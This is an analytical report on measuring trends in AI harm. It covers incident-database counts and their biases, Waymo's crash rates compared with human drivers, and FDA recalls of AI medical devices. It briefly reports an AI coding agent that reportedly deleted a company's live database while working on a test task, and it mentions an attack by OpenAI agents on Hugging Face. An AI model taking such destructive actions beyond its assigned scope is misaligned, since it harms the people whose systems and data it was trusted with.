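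Some of this delay comes from the editors' backlog. In September 2026 they added a 2022 case in which a Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife. In other cases, AI's role becomes known late. A man stabbed three young boys in Zurich in October 2024, but the AIID record dates from September 2026, when journalists covering his trial reported that he had used ChatGPT in planning the attack.

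For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between an event and a report about it. The median of their fitted curve is about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. Delay makes the latest year's count too low, which tends to hide growth. But if editors become faster, the latest count will include a larger share of that year's incidents than earlier counts did at the same point, and it will rise even if the number of incidents does not.

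Editors also decide where to look. During Kosovo's 2026 election, Atherton responded to reports of AI-generated videos by searching the local press and working backwards through earlier coverage. At least 15 of the 148 new records that quarter came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, including 14 of the 25 in the roundup's political influence category. This was one of the clusters that led Atherton to warn against reading such counts as frequencies.

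The search partly corrects a bias towards English-language media. The previous quarter's search of Balkan sources had found fake medical advertisements, some from 2023 and 2024, that used the faces of Croatian public figures. As a database extends its search to more languages, its count will rise even if the amount of harm stays constant.

Incident counts can also fall because too little effort goes into collecting reports. The security firm RockCyber cites an analysis of the AI Incident Database that attributed a dip in new records in 2022 to limits on collection rather than to a fall in incidents.

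In November 2024, AIM switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models for classifying events. The rise from 92 incidents a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025 spans this break in the series. The OECD is relabelling older entries with the new method, which should gradually make the years more comparable.

AIM also counts some events twice. It attaches new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. On 10 and 11 September 2026, AIM created two incidents about misuse of Anthropic's Claude models. Both incidents mention groups in Yemen and appear to come from the same company report. AIM has also merged unrelated events. An entry from 4 September combines the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July with a copyright lawsuit.

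If duplicates make up a constant share of entries, they distort the level of the count more than its trend. But that share could rise as AI failures become bigger stories, because a story that stays in the news for weeks has more chances to be entered again than one that fades in four days.

Other AIM entries record no event involving an AI system. In September 2026 the chief executive of the Australian bank ANZ warned of job losses from AI, and a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India warned about AI in finance. AIM listed each warning as a hazard, as it did a disagreement between a cryptocurrency founder and an investor over whether AI would crash the price of Bitcoin. Of 16 entries on AIM's front page from the first half of that month, eight were hazards, and four of those recorded only warnings, proposals or opinions.

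A count that includes speeches about a danger will grow as people worry more, even if the danger does not. Leaving out hazards removes most of this problem, but the incident label is not always reliable either. The OECD monitor classified one account of job losses as an incident even though its explanation described the account as "unverified and anonymous".

### A check against California's collision reports

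Most kinds of AI have no complete record of incidents to check news reports against. Driverless cars in California are an exception, and Abraham and colleagues used the state's mandatory collision reports to test the AIID. They compared 75 driverless-car incidents from the AIID, covering July 2014 to February 2025, with the state's record from 2019 onwards.

The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. Allowing for slow reporting raised it to at most 0.199, at a lag of two months, and this was not statistically significant.

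The researchers then tried a coarser test. They used the same rules to sort the months in each series into six phases borrowed from the study of epidemics, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The labels matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

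Part of that mismatch comes from the method, which labels a month "no evidenced occurrence" whenever the AIID has no driverless-car incidents for it. That happened in 46 of the 85 months, and California's series never receives that label. The two labels matched in 13 of the other 39 months. The paper's description also contains an error, since the dates it gives for the comparison span 74 months, not 85.

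A search for turning points gave a similar result. An algorithm found five in the state's record and three in the AIID's, and only two coincided. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its service. Its collisions in the state's record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID measure rose over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but the AIID gave no sign that a large fleet had left the roads.

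Mileage figures were available for December 2020 to November 2024. In that period the AIID listed 39 incidents and the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate trended down by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. If that trend were real, the rate would have fallen by about 1.1 over the period, a large improvement. But random variation would produce a slope at least this steep about 27 percent of the time if nothing had changed (p = 0.274).

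Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than more dangerous driving. The data are compatible with that explanation but too sparse to establish it. The incidents also come from several places, while the miles come only from California. As companies expanded into other states, the calculation would have included their incidents there but not their miles, making the rate look worse than it was. One of the 75 incidents is a complaint about how Tesla described its driver-assistance software rather than an event on the road.

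The trend in the raw count depends on how the analyst dates the incidents. When incidents were sorted by the date they happened, one statistical model showed the count rising 44 percent about every 37 months, but a straight-line fit to the same series showed no significant trend. When they were sorted by the date of the report, the trend was downward.

They conclude that no formula can recover the true phases from AIID data alone, and propose that panels of experts interpret the incidents instead. To show how this could work, they interpreted the record themselves. They left out Teslas, because a human supervises them, and concentrated on California. They assumed that a company operating in the same area rarely makes its cars more dangerous, since that would hurt profits. On that assumption, a rise in incidents must come mainly from more driving. They picked out three events as marking a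 change in risk: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022, and the Cruise dragging in 2023.

The method found important changes in how many cars were on the road, but it cannot show whether the cars became safer, because it assumes that they did not become more dangerous. Companies seeking profit sometimes make a product more dangerous, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. They also knew how events had turned out, so the exercise does not test whether a panel could have recognised the changes at the time.

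The next section takes up crash rates calculated from mandatory reports, which avoid most of these problems.

### What news counts are good for

News reports are much better at showing that a kind of harm exists, which takes only one well-documented case, than at showing how often it happens. For example, in the spring of 2026 the AIID added a case in which an AI coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database while working on a task in a separate test environment. An engineer deciding what an agent may access can use that information without knowing how many agents completed similar tasks safely.

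The databases can also show when the types of reported harm change. According to TIME magazine, driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the AIID before 2023. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. Reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. Editors' choices could account for the exact multiple, but they are unlikely to account for all of a shift that large.

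This shift affects how well the total measures learning from experience. In the AIID's batch for May to July 2026, scams, political influence and synthetic sexual images made up 64 of the 148 records. Most of these involve people deliberately using AI to deceive or abuse others. Making a video generator more reliable might increase the number of such incidents.

News counts can also set a lower bound on harm. Abraham and colleagues had 793 collision reports from California alone, while the AIID had 75 driverless-car incidents from all locations over a longer period. The AIID captured fewer than one in ten of the collisions known to the state. Most of the missing collisions were probably minor, but the comparison gives some idea of how far the true number can exceed the recorded one, even for a technology that reporters follow closely.

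The AIID gives a firmer lower bound than AIM, whose total includes duplicates and warnings. But that bound still depends on the accuracy of the press, and most AIID titles contain the word "reportedly" or "allegedly".

The gap may be wider for AI agents, whose failures often happen inside companies. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus highlighted an Axios report of tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents from OpenAI and other developers (*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus 2026). He notes that most are not known to have caused real-world harm, so many would not qualify for the AIID. A week earlier, the newest record in the database, which covers all types of AI and all years, was number 1697.

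## Crashes per mile in driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-measured use of AI. Companies that run them in the United States must report crashes, and the market leader, Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars drive.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. According to Waymo, they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo's crash rate could have risen over time and still been far below the human rate, so this comparison doesn't show the trend. Its injury-crash rate appears to have held steady or fallen slightly as its fleet grew. The data make a large rise unlikely, but they don't show whether the rate fell modestly or stayed the same.

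### What companies must report

Abraham and colleagues note that companies testing driverless cars in California must report collisions within ten days and mileage once a year, and face penalties if they don't. Researchers studying paid driverless rides have also used mileage that companies file with a second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission.

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) was switched on within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers the whole country, but researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this limit by comparing types of crash instead of rates.

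NHTSA raised the reporting threshold on 16 June 2025. Until then, companies had to report any crash that caused any property damage. They may now leave out a crash without injuries if the damage is $1,000 or less, unless only one vehicle was involved or the driverless car struck something. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its total crash rate with that of human drivers because of this change. It expects the change not to affect its counts of injury and airbag crashes, which companies must still report.

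Mengesha and colleagues estimated that crash reports per million miles fell between 2024 and 2025. The reporting change probably explains part of that fall, because companies did not have to report as many minor crashes in the second half of 2025.

The mileage in that estimate also looks too high. Waymo's own figures are about 39 million miles for 2024 and 120 million for 2025, roughly two-thirds of what the researchers assumed for all driverless cars. Dividing the same crash reports by Waymo's miles alone gives 13.6 reports per million miles in 2024 and 8.5 in 2025. Both rates are overstated, because the crash count includes other companies' cars but the mileage doesn't. The rate still falls by 38 percent, compared with 43 percent in the original estimate.

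### Minor crashes since 2014

The earliest rates come from California's test programme. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* covers September 2014 to March 2017 and finds one crash every 42,017 miles, or about 24 per million. Conventional cars went about 500,000 miles between crashes. The gap is partly due to reporting, because test companies had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers often don't. In the most common type of crash, another vehicle ran into the back of a stationary test car, and 60 percent of the cars were hit at relative speeds below 10 miles per hour.

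*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) lists 63 Waymo crashes in 4.1 million test miles from 2015 to 2019, or 15 per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 and estimates 116 million miles driven, which gives 5.6 per million.

The figures fall from 24 to 15 to 5.6, but the first two come from test programmes in one state, and the last comes from driverless taxis in three states after NHTSA had raised its threshold. Waymo's minor crashes may well have become rarer, though these figures don't measure by how much.

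The insurance paper also shows how a poor mileage estimate can distort a local rate. It divides the 116 million miles among cities according to each city's share of Waymo's total past driving. This gives Austin 7.3 million miles and about 10 crashes per million miles, the highest rate of the four cities. Waymo's city figures show its cars drove 9.5 million miles in Austin between October 2025 and March 2026 alone, so the true Austin rate for the paper's longer period must be below 8.

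### Waymo's injury-crash rate

Injury crashes make a better series because their reporting threshold did not change. The first row below comes from a paper by Waymo employees (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), and the rest come from successive versions of Waymo's safety web page. Each row is a running total since driverless service began.

| Data through | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Published by |
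|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 0.6 | 2.80 | −80% | Kusano and colleagues |
| September 2025 | 127.2 million | 0.74 | 3.97 | −81% | Waymo |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% | Waymo |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% | Waymo |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Waymo |

Two releases between the first and second rows fit the same pattern. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* reports that the first version of the web page, in 2024, covered 22 million miles and showed 73 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In June 2025, the reduction was 80 percent over 96 million miles, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

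The early figures are too uncertain to show a trend. Waymo first reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles, according to 9to5Google (2023). The revised paper gives 0.6 for the same miles. Those rates correspond to about three and four crashes, so reclassifying a single crash could account for the difference. In October 2024 Waymo began counting crashes whose written descriptions mention an injury of unknown severity, which added eight crashes to the injury count.

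In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues found no reported injuries in Waymo's first million driverless miles. A fleet with today's average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles has about an even chance of going a million miles without one, so this result doesn't show that the cars were safer then.

Running totals also hide recent changes. Subtracting each release's totals from the next release's gives figures for each period. Waymo reports the number of crashes avoided and the percentage reduction, which imply the number of crashes that happened. The cumulative figures for June 2026 are 841 fewer injury crashes and a reduction of 82.12 percent, which imply that human drivers would have had 1,024 and Waymo had 183.

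| Period | Miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 127.2 million | 94 | 0.74 | 39 | 0.31 |
| October to December 2025 | 43.5 million | 28 | 0.64 | 9 | 0.21 |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 million | 34 | 0.68 | 18 | 0.36 |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 million | 27 | 0.53 | 14 | 0.28 |

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that Waymo's total reached 127 million miles in September 2025. The total had taken years to reach that level, then more than doubled in the next nine months. In those nine months Waymo had 89 injury crashes in 144.1 million miles, or 0.62 per million, 16 percent below the earlier rate.

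There were so few crashes that the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a 37 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. The airbag rate fell by only 7 percent, and its swings from quarter to quarter show how much chance affects these figures. The calculation also assumes that Waymo did not revise its older counts between releases.

The most severe crashes are rarer still. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death by September 2025 and still three by June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 28 over the miles added between those dates. The June 2026 count may rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

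### Did the roads get easier?

A lower rate could mean that Waymo's cars improved or that they drove in safer places. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to the areas where its cars drive, so the benchmark can help distinguish the two. It was 3.97 injury crashes per million miles for driving up to September 2025, but works out at about 3.60 for driving since then. Human drivers would therefore have crashed 9 percent less often on the newer miles. Relative to the benchmark, Waymo's rate fell by about 8 percent, compared with 16 percent before the adjustment.

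Comparing the same cities over time gives a more favourable result.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles, up to September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 | Human benchmark, all miles to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.88 | 0.48 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.84 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.63 | 0.48 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | – | 0.81 | 6.44 |

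Waymo's crash rate fell in all four cities with earlier data. The Atlanta figure covers all its driving there. Los Angeles, where Waymo's rate is high, grew from 20 to 29 percent of its miles, which raised the overall rate. If the mix of cities had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen by 22 percent. San Francisco accounts for most of that drop, and the human benchmark there also fell sharply as Waymo's cars drove more in safer parts of the area.

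Crashes per mile fell by 8 to 22 percent, depending on the adjustment, though any of these falls could be due to chance. The rate did not rise noticeably as the fleet expanded, which is reassuring because careless expansion could easily have made the service more dangerous.

Waymo's injury rate has fallen more slowly than it would on a typical learning curve. On the industrial curves described earlier, each doubling of total use cuts the cumulative failure rate by 19 to 34 percent. Waymo's total miles more than doubled after September 2025, while its cumulative injury rate fell by 9 percent. Waymo had already done much of its learning in supervised testing before the data series begins.

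Better software may also be unable to prevent many of the remaining crashes. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, a type often caused by the other driver failing to stop. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was due to a mechanical failure, in which a wheel came off.

The total number of injury crashes still grew, and Waymo's cars had almost as many in nine months as in all the years before. Whether the service adds to road injuries overall depends on the driving it replaces. If a Waymo mile carries 18 percent of the usual risk, the service adds injuries only when more than 82 percent of its miles are ones that nobody would otherwise have driven. Empty trips between passengers count towards that share, but it seems unlikely to get so high. Waymo uses the wrong test when it argues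 that crashes would increase only if its service raised the total distance people travel by car by more than 80 percent.

### How fair is the comparison with human drivers?

The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, and is based on police crash records and estimates of distance driven. Waymo raises the injury benchmark because it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 percent to 74 percent. Waymo's advantage in airbag crashes is also 82 percent with no such adjustment, so the adjustment cannot explain most of the gap.

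Comparisons can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. Police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in the United States in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driverless fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so 3.3 is the right figure to compare it with. Using 1.9 would make Waymo look about 1.7 times worse relative to human drivers than it is.

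The benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. It is the right group for estimating how Waymo changes safety on today's roads, but a sober driver in a new car is a harder standard. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to test the effect of vehicle age, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than newer ones. Vehicle age therefore made little difference, though these figures do not separate out sober drivers.

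Waymo's advantage depends heavily on where the cars drive. Its cumulative injury rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. As a result, Waymo's rate is 90 percent lower than the benchmark in San Francisco but 65 percent lower in Los Angeles. Expanding into places where people already drive safely could shrink the percentage even if Waymo's cars drove as well as before.

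The reduction in crashes also depends on their severity. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark but only 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. The reduction also differs by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles. By June 2026 the reduction for front-to-rear crashes was 48 percent. Many of the crashes Waymo reported were very minor, with 41 percent changing the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour.

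Some of Waymo's advantage may come from having fewer people in its cars, which have no driver and are sometimes empty. But the injury count also includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. Airbags inflate whether or not a seat is occupied, so the airbag result suggests that empty seats are not the main explanation.

The comparison applies to limited conditions. The cities where Waymo operates get little snow, and Waymo has not adjusted the benchmark for time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concerns that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Crash rates also leave out other kinds of harm. In March 2026, a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, an incident that would not have counted as a crash.

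Too few deaths have occurred to compare fatality rates. Road crashes in America kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would barely be distinguishable from average. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category and does not publish a separate fatality rate.

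Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software driving in place of the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but not about new kinds that only driverless cars would cause.

### Checks by outside researchers

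Waymo's employees wrote most of these studies, and the company has an interest in the result. But federal law requires it to report the crashes, peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, and anyone can download its list of crashes and match it to NHTSA's records. The mileage is harder to check, because outside researchers also get it from the company.

The strongest outside check is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion miles driven by people in the same four areas. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The IIHS counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, including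 some without injuries, so one would expect a smaller reduction than Waymo's 82 percent.

The exception was Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's page, however, shows 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin by June 2026. The two results count different crashes over different periods. Waymo had driven only 6.3 million miles in Austin by September 2025, and the IIHS data stop nine months before that, so the IIHS result for Austin is based on little driving. Waymo's cars may also have done worse when they were new to the city.

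*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among all driverless operators with the mix among human drivers, without using mileage data. If intersection crashes fall by more than other types, they should make up a smaller share of the total. The paper concludes that its evidence supports the same conclusion as the rate studies. But comparing shares cannot detect a change that affects all crash types equally, so it cannot show whether driverless cars as a whole are getting safer.

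### Cruise and Tesla

Waymo's record does not represent the whole industry. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared fleets in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's. The comparison covered about 1 million driverless miles for Waymo and about 750,000 for Cruise.

Cruise withdrew after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Its exit alone would have lowered the industry's average crash rate, which is another composition effect. An industry-wide rate that spans 2023 therefore combines the effect of Cruise's exit with any real improvement. Waymo's series avoids this problem but is subject to survivorship bias, because it covers only a company that stayed in the market.

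Mandatory reporting also depends on companies being honest. In its first federal reports on the October 2023 crash, Cruise left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and it later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

Tesla's robotaxis are difficult to compare with Waymo's. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could intervene. The crash rate for those trips therefore reflects both the software and the employee. *Initial Indications* found that test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers did, while some driverless fleets crashed more often, so a crash rate with a safety driver is a poor guide to the rate without one.

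Small fleets also provide little evidence about injury rates. Over 100,000 miles in Austin, a fleet as safe as the average human driver would have a 72 percent chance of causing no injury crash, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have a 95 percent chance. An operator with no injury crashes over that distance could be as safe as either.

### The freeway suspensions

Waymo had much less experience on freeways than on city streets. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a closed construction zone and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). The cars kept running on city streets, where they provided more than half a million rides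 a week.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so these events would not count toward an injury-crash rate. They were still potentially serious hazards, because workers in a closed construction zone do not expect traffic. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it would have excluded any freeway crash. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

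Even a rate that included freeways might hardly change at first. Suppose that 2 percent of Waymo's miles were on freeways and that its cars had five times as many injury crashes per mile there as in the city (both figures are invented). The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, a smaller change than it has shown from one quarter to the next. A regulator watching only the average would probably put the increase down to chance and miss the higher risk on freeways.

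## Recalls and adverse-event reports

Crash rates don't count faults that have not yet caused a crash, such as driving into a closed freeway lane. Recall records include many of these faults, because a manufacturer can recall a product before it hurts anyone. A recall is a formal correction or withdrawal of a product already in use, and for AI it is often a software update.

In medicine, regulators also receive adverse-event reports, which describe cases where a patient was or could have been harmed while a medical device was in use. Neither recalls nor adverse-event reports include how much people used the product, and both depend on how hard somebody looked for problems.

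### Who files them, and what a rise can mean

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the correction or removal of a product as a recall when the product breaks a law that the agency would otherwise go to court to enforce. Manufacturers start almost all recalls, though the FDA can order one, according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025). The manufacturer also works out the cause, and the FDA checks its reasoning.

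Recalls vary widely in seriousness. Class I covers products that have a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death, Class II covers those that may cause temporary or reversible harm, and Class III covers those unlikely to cause harm.

Carmakers file recalls with the road safety regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to Waymo about a recall, requires eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. Medical device manufacturers must send adverse-event reports to the FDA, while doctors and other health workers may do so voluntarily.

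More recalls can mean more failures or better detection. In September 2025, Waymo found through its own fleet monitoring that one of its cars had slowed for a school bus and then driven on too early. Police had not issued a citation. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this was the first known case of a fault that led to a recall. A company that did not review its cars' behaviour might have found the fault much later.

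Companies can also fix a fault through a software update without calling it a recall. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) notes that its count omits these updates. A manufacturer that patches its product quietly will therefore have a better recall record than one that reports every safety fix.

### How often manufacturers recall AI medical devices

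Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 percent. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one recall, which gave a total of 182, or about 19 for every 100 devices on the market. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the figures.

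*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) covers 903 devices authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8 percent, and half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. The recall count comes from an earlier paper, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, so the two papers do not confirm each other. The gap between 43 and 60 recalled devices is large for such similar lists, and probably comes mostly from how the two teams matched devices to recall records.

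Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues studied, diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109, and delayed or lost functions caused 44. Chen and colleagues examined the underlying causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. Manufacturers blamed software design for 42 percent and were still investigating 23 percent. Many of the devices combine software with hardware. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of such products, but only 2.1 percent of standalone software.

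The share of devices recalled so far is a poor measure of risk, because many of the devices are new. Lee and colleagues therefore estimated that 96.6 percent of devices are still free of recalls after one year, 93.5 percent after three and 91.8 percent after five. Those figures imply that 3.4 percent of devices are first recalled in their first year. Of the devices not yet recalled, about 1.6 percent a year are recalled in the second and third years, and about 0.9 percent a year in the fourth and fifth.

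| Time since FDA clearance | First recalls per 100 device-years |
|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.5 |
| Years 2 and 3 | 1.6 |
| Years 4 and 5 | 0.9 |

A fall of about three-quarters can look like a learning curve even when no one has learned to build better devices. Suppose that 10 of 100 devices have a serious flaw, and that each year manufacturers discover half of the remaining flaws. They recall five devices in the first year and two or three in the second. The rate halves because recalled devices are no longer counted, so fewer flawed ones remain to be found. The other 90 devices were sound from the start.

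A better test of learning would compare devices from different authorisation years at the same age, for example the share of 2018 devices and the share of 2022 devices recalled within two years. Lee and colleagues' curve pools all years, so it cannot show whether newer devices are safer. Listing recalls by authorisation year would be worse, because the newest devices have had the least time to be recalled and would almost always look safest. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that recalls declined for devices cleared between 2020 and 2023, and warned that this shorter time might partly explain the decline.

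Even a fair comparison by device age would count a program that reads ten scans a week the same as one that reads ten thousand, because it counts devices rather than uses. Hospitals rarely keep the records needed to calculate harm per use.

### Are AI devices recalled more than others?

Most medical devices in the United States reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The route does not require tests on patients. Nearly all AI devices take it too, so other 510(k) devices are the obvious comparison.

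Dhawan and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 11.1 percent of the 48,376 devices cleared this way between 2008 and 2023. The recall rate for AI devices, 4.8 or 6.3 percent, is about half that. This doesn't show that AI devices are safer, because half of the 48,376 devices had been on the market for more than 9.6 years, much longer than most AI devices.

An estimated 8.2 percent of AI devices have a recall within five years. For the wider group, the figure would be about 5.9 percent if recalls came at a steady pace. Recalls tend to come early, so the true figure is probably higher than that, but it should be below 11.1 percent. The AI estimate falls within this range, so these studies don't show that manufacturers recall AI devices more or less often than other devices of the same age.

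Lee and colleagues found that 43 percent of AI device recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices, and they suggest that the FDA's process may overlook early failures. At least some of the difference arises because AI devices are newer and have had less time for late recalls. If recalls came at a steady pace, the first year would account for half of all recalls in a group of devices followed for two years, but only a tenth in a group followed for ten.

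The products also differ. AI devices are mostly radiology products, while the wider group includes sutures, wound dressings and surgical implants, which manufacturers recall for reasons such as holes in sterile packaging. Chen and colleagues attribute 46 percent of AI recalls to software, compared with 9 percent of recalls in the wider group.

Ordinary medical software would be a closer match, and Chen and colleagues identified 3,071 software-related devices. However, they found those devices by searching recall records, which leave out software that was never recalled, so their data can show why software recalls happen but not how often.

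### The link with missing clinical tests

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Clinical validation here means testing on past patient data or in a prospective trial. The estimate adjusts for medical specialty, the type of company and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

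Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their raw numbers. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6 percent of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8 percent of those without one, and 7.2 percent of those for which the information was missing. Most of that gap disappeared after they adjusted for other features, including whether a product contained hardware. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7 percent chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without one, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

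Clinical testing may well prevent recalls, since a trial can reveal errors before a product goes on sale. But companies that skip it may differ in other ways, and neither study measures how widely hospitals used each device, which probably matters a great deal. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls and almost 99 percent of the recalled units. The researchers suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. A simpler explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault.

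Recalls were also slow to finish. When Lee and colleagues' study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

### What adverse-event reports add

Ren and colleagues found adverse-event reports for only 52 of the 903 AI devices in the FDA's database. They also searched the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found neither an adverse-event report nor a safety notice, so the recall was the only public sign of trouble they found.

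Among recalled devices with reports or notices, the most common problem was how people used them, for example in ways the manufacturer did not expect. Such a report doesn't show whether the device, its instructions or the user was at fault.

Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* summarizes a Reuters count of at least 1,401 FDA reports about AI devices, of which at least 115 (about 8 percent) mentioned problems with software or algorithms. It would be a mistake to count all 1,401 reports as AI failures, but some of those that don't mention software or algorithms may still involve AI, because a nurse who sees a wrong reading may not know what produced it.

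### TruDi before and after AI

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when its maker, the Johnson & Johnson unit Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026) gives Reuters figures for adverse-event reports before and after the change.

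| | Before AI (about 3 years) | After AI (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported malfunctions and adverse events | 7 malfunctions and 1 injury | at least 100 |
| Patients reportedly injured | 1 | at least 10 |

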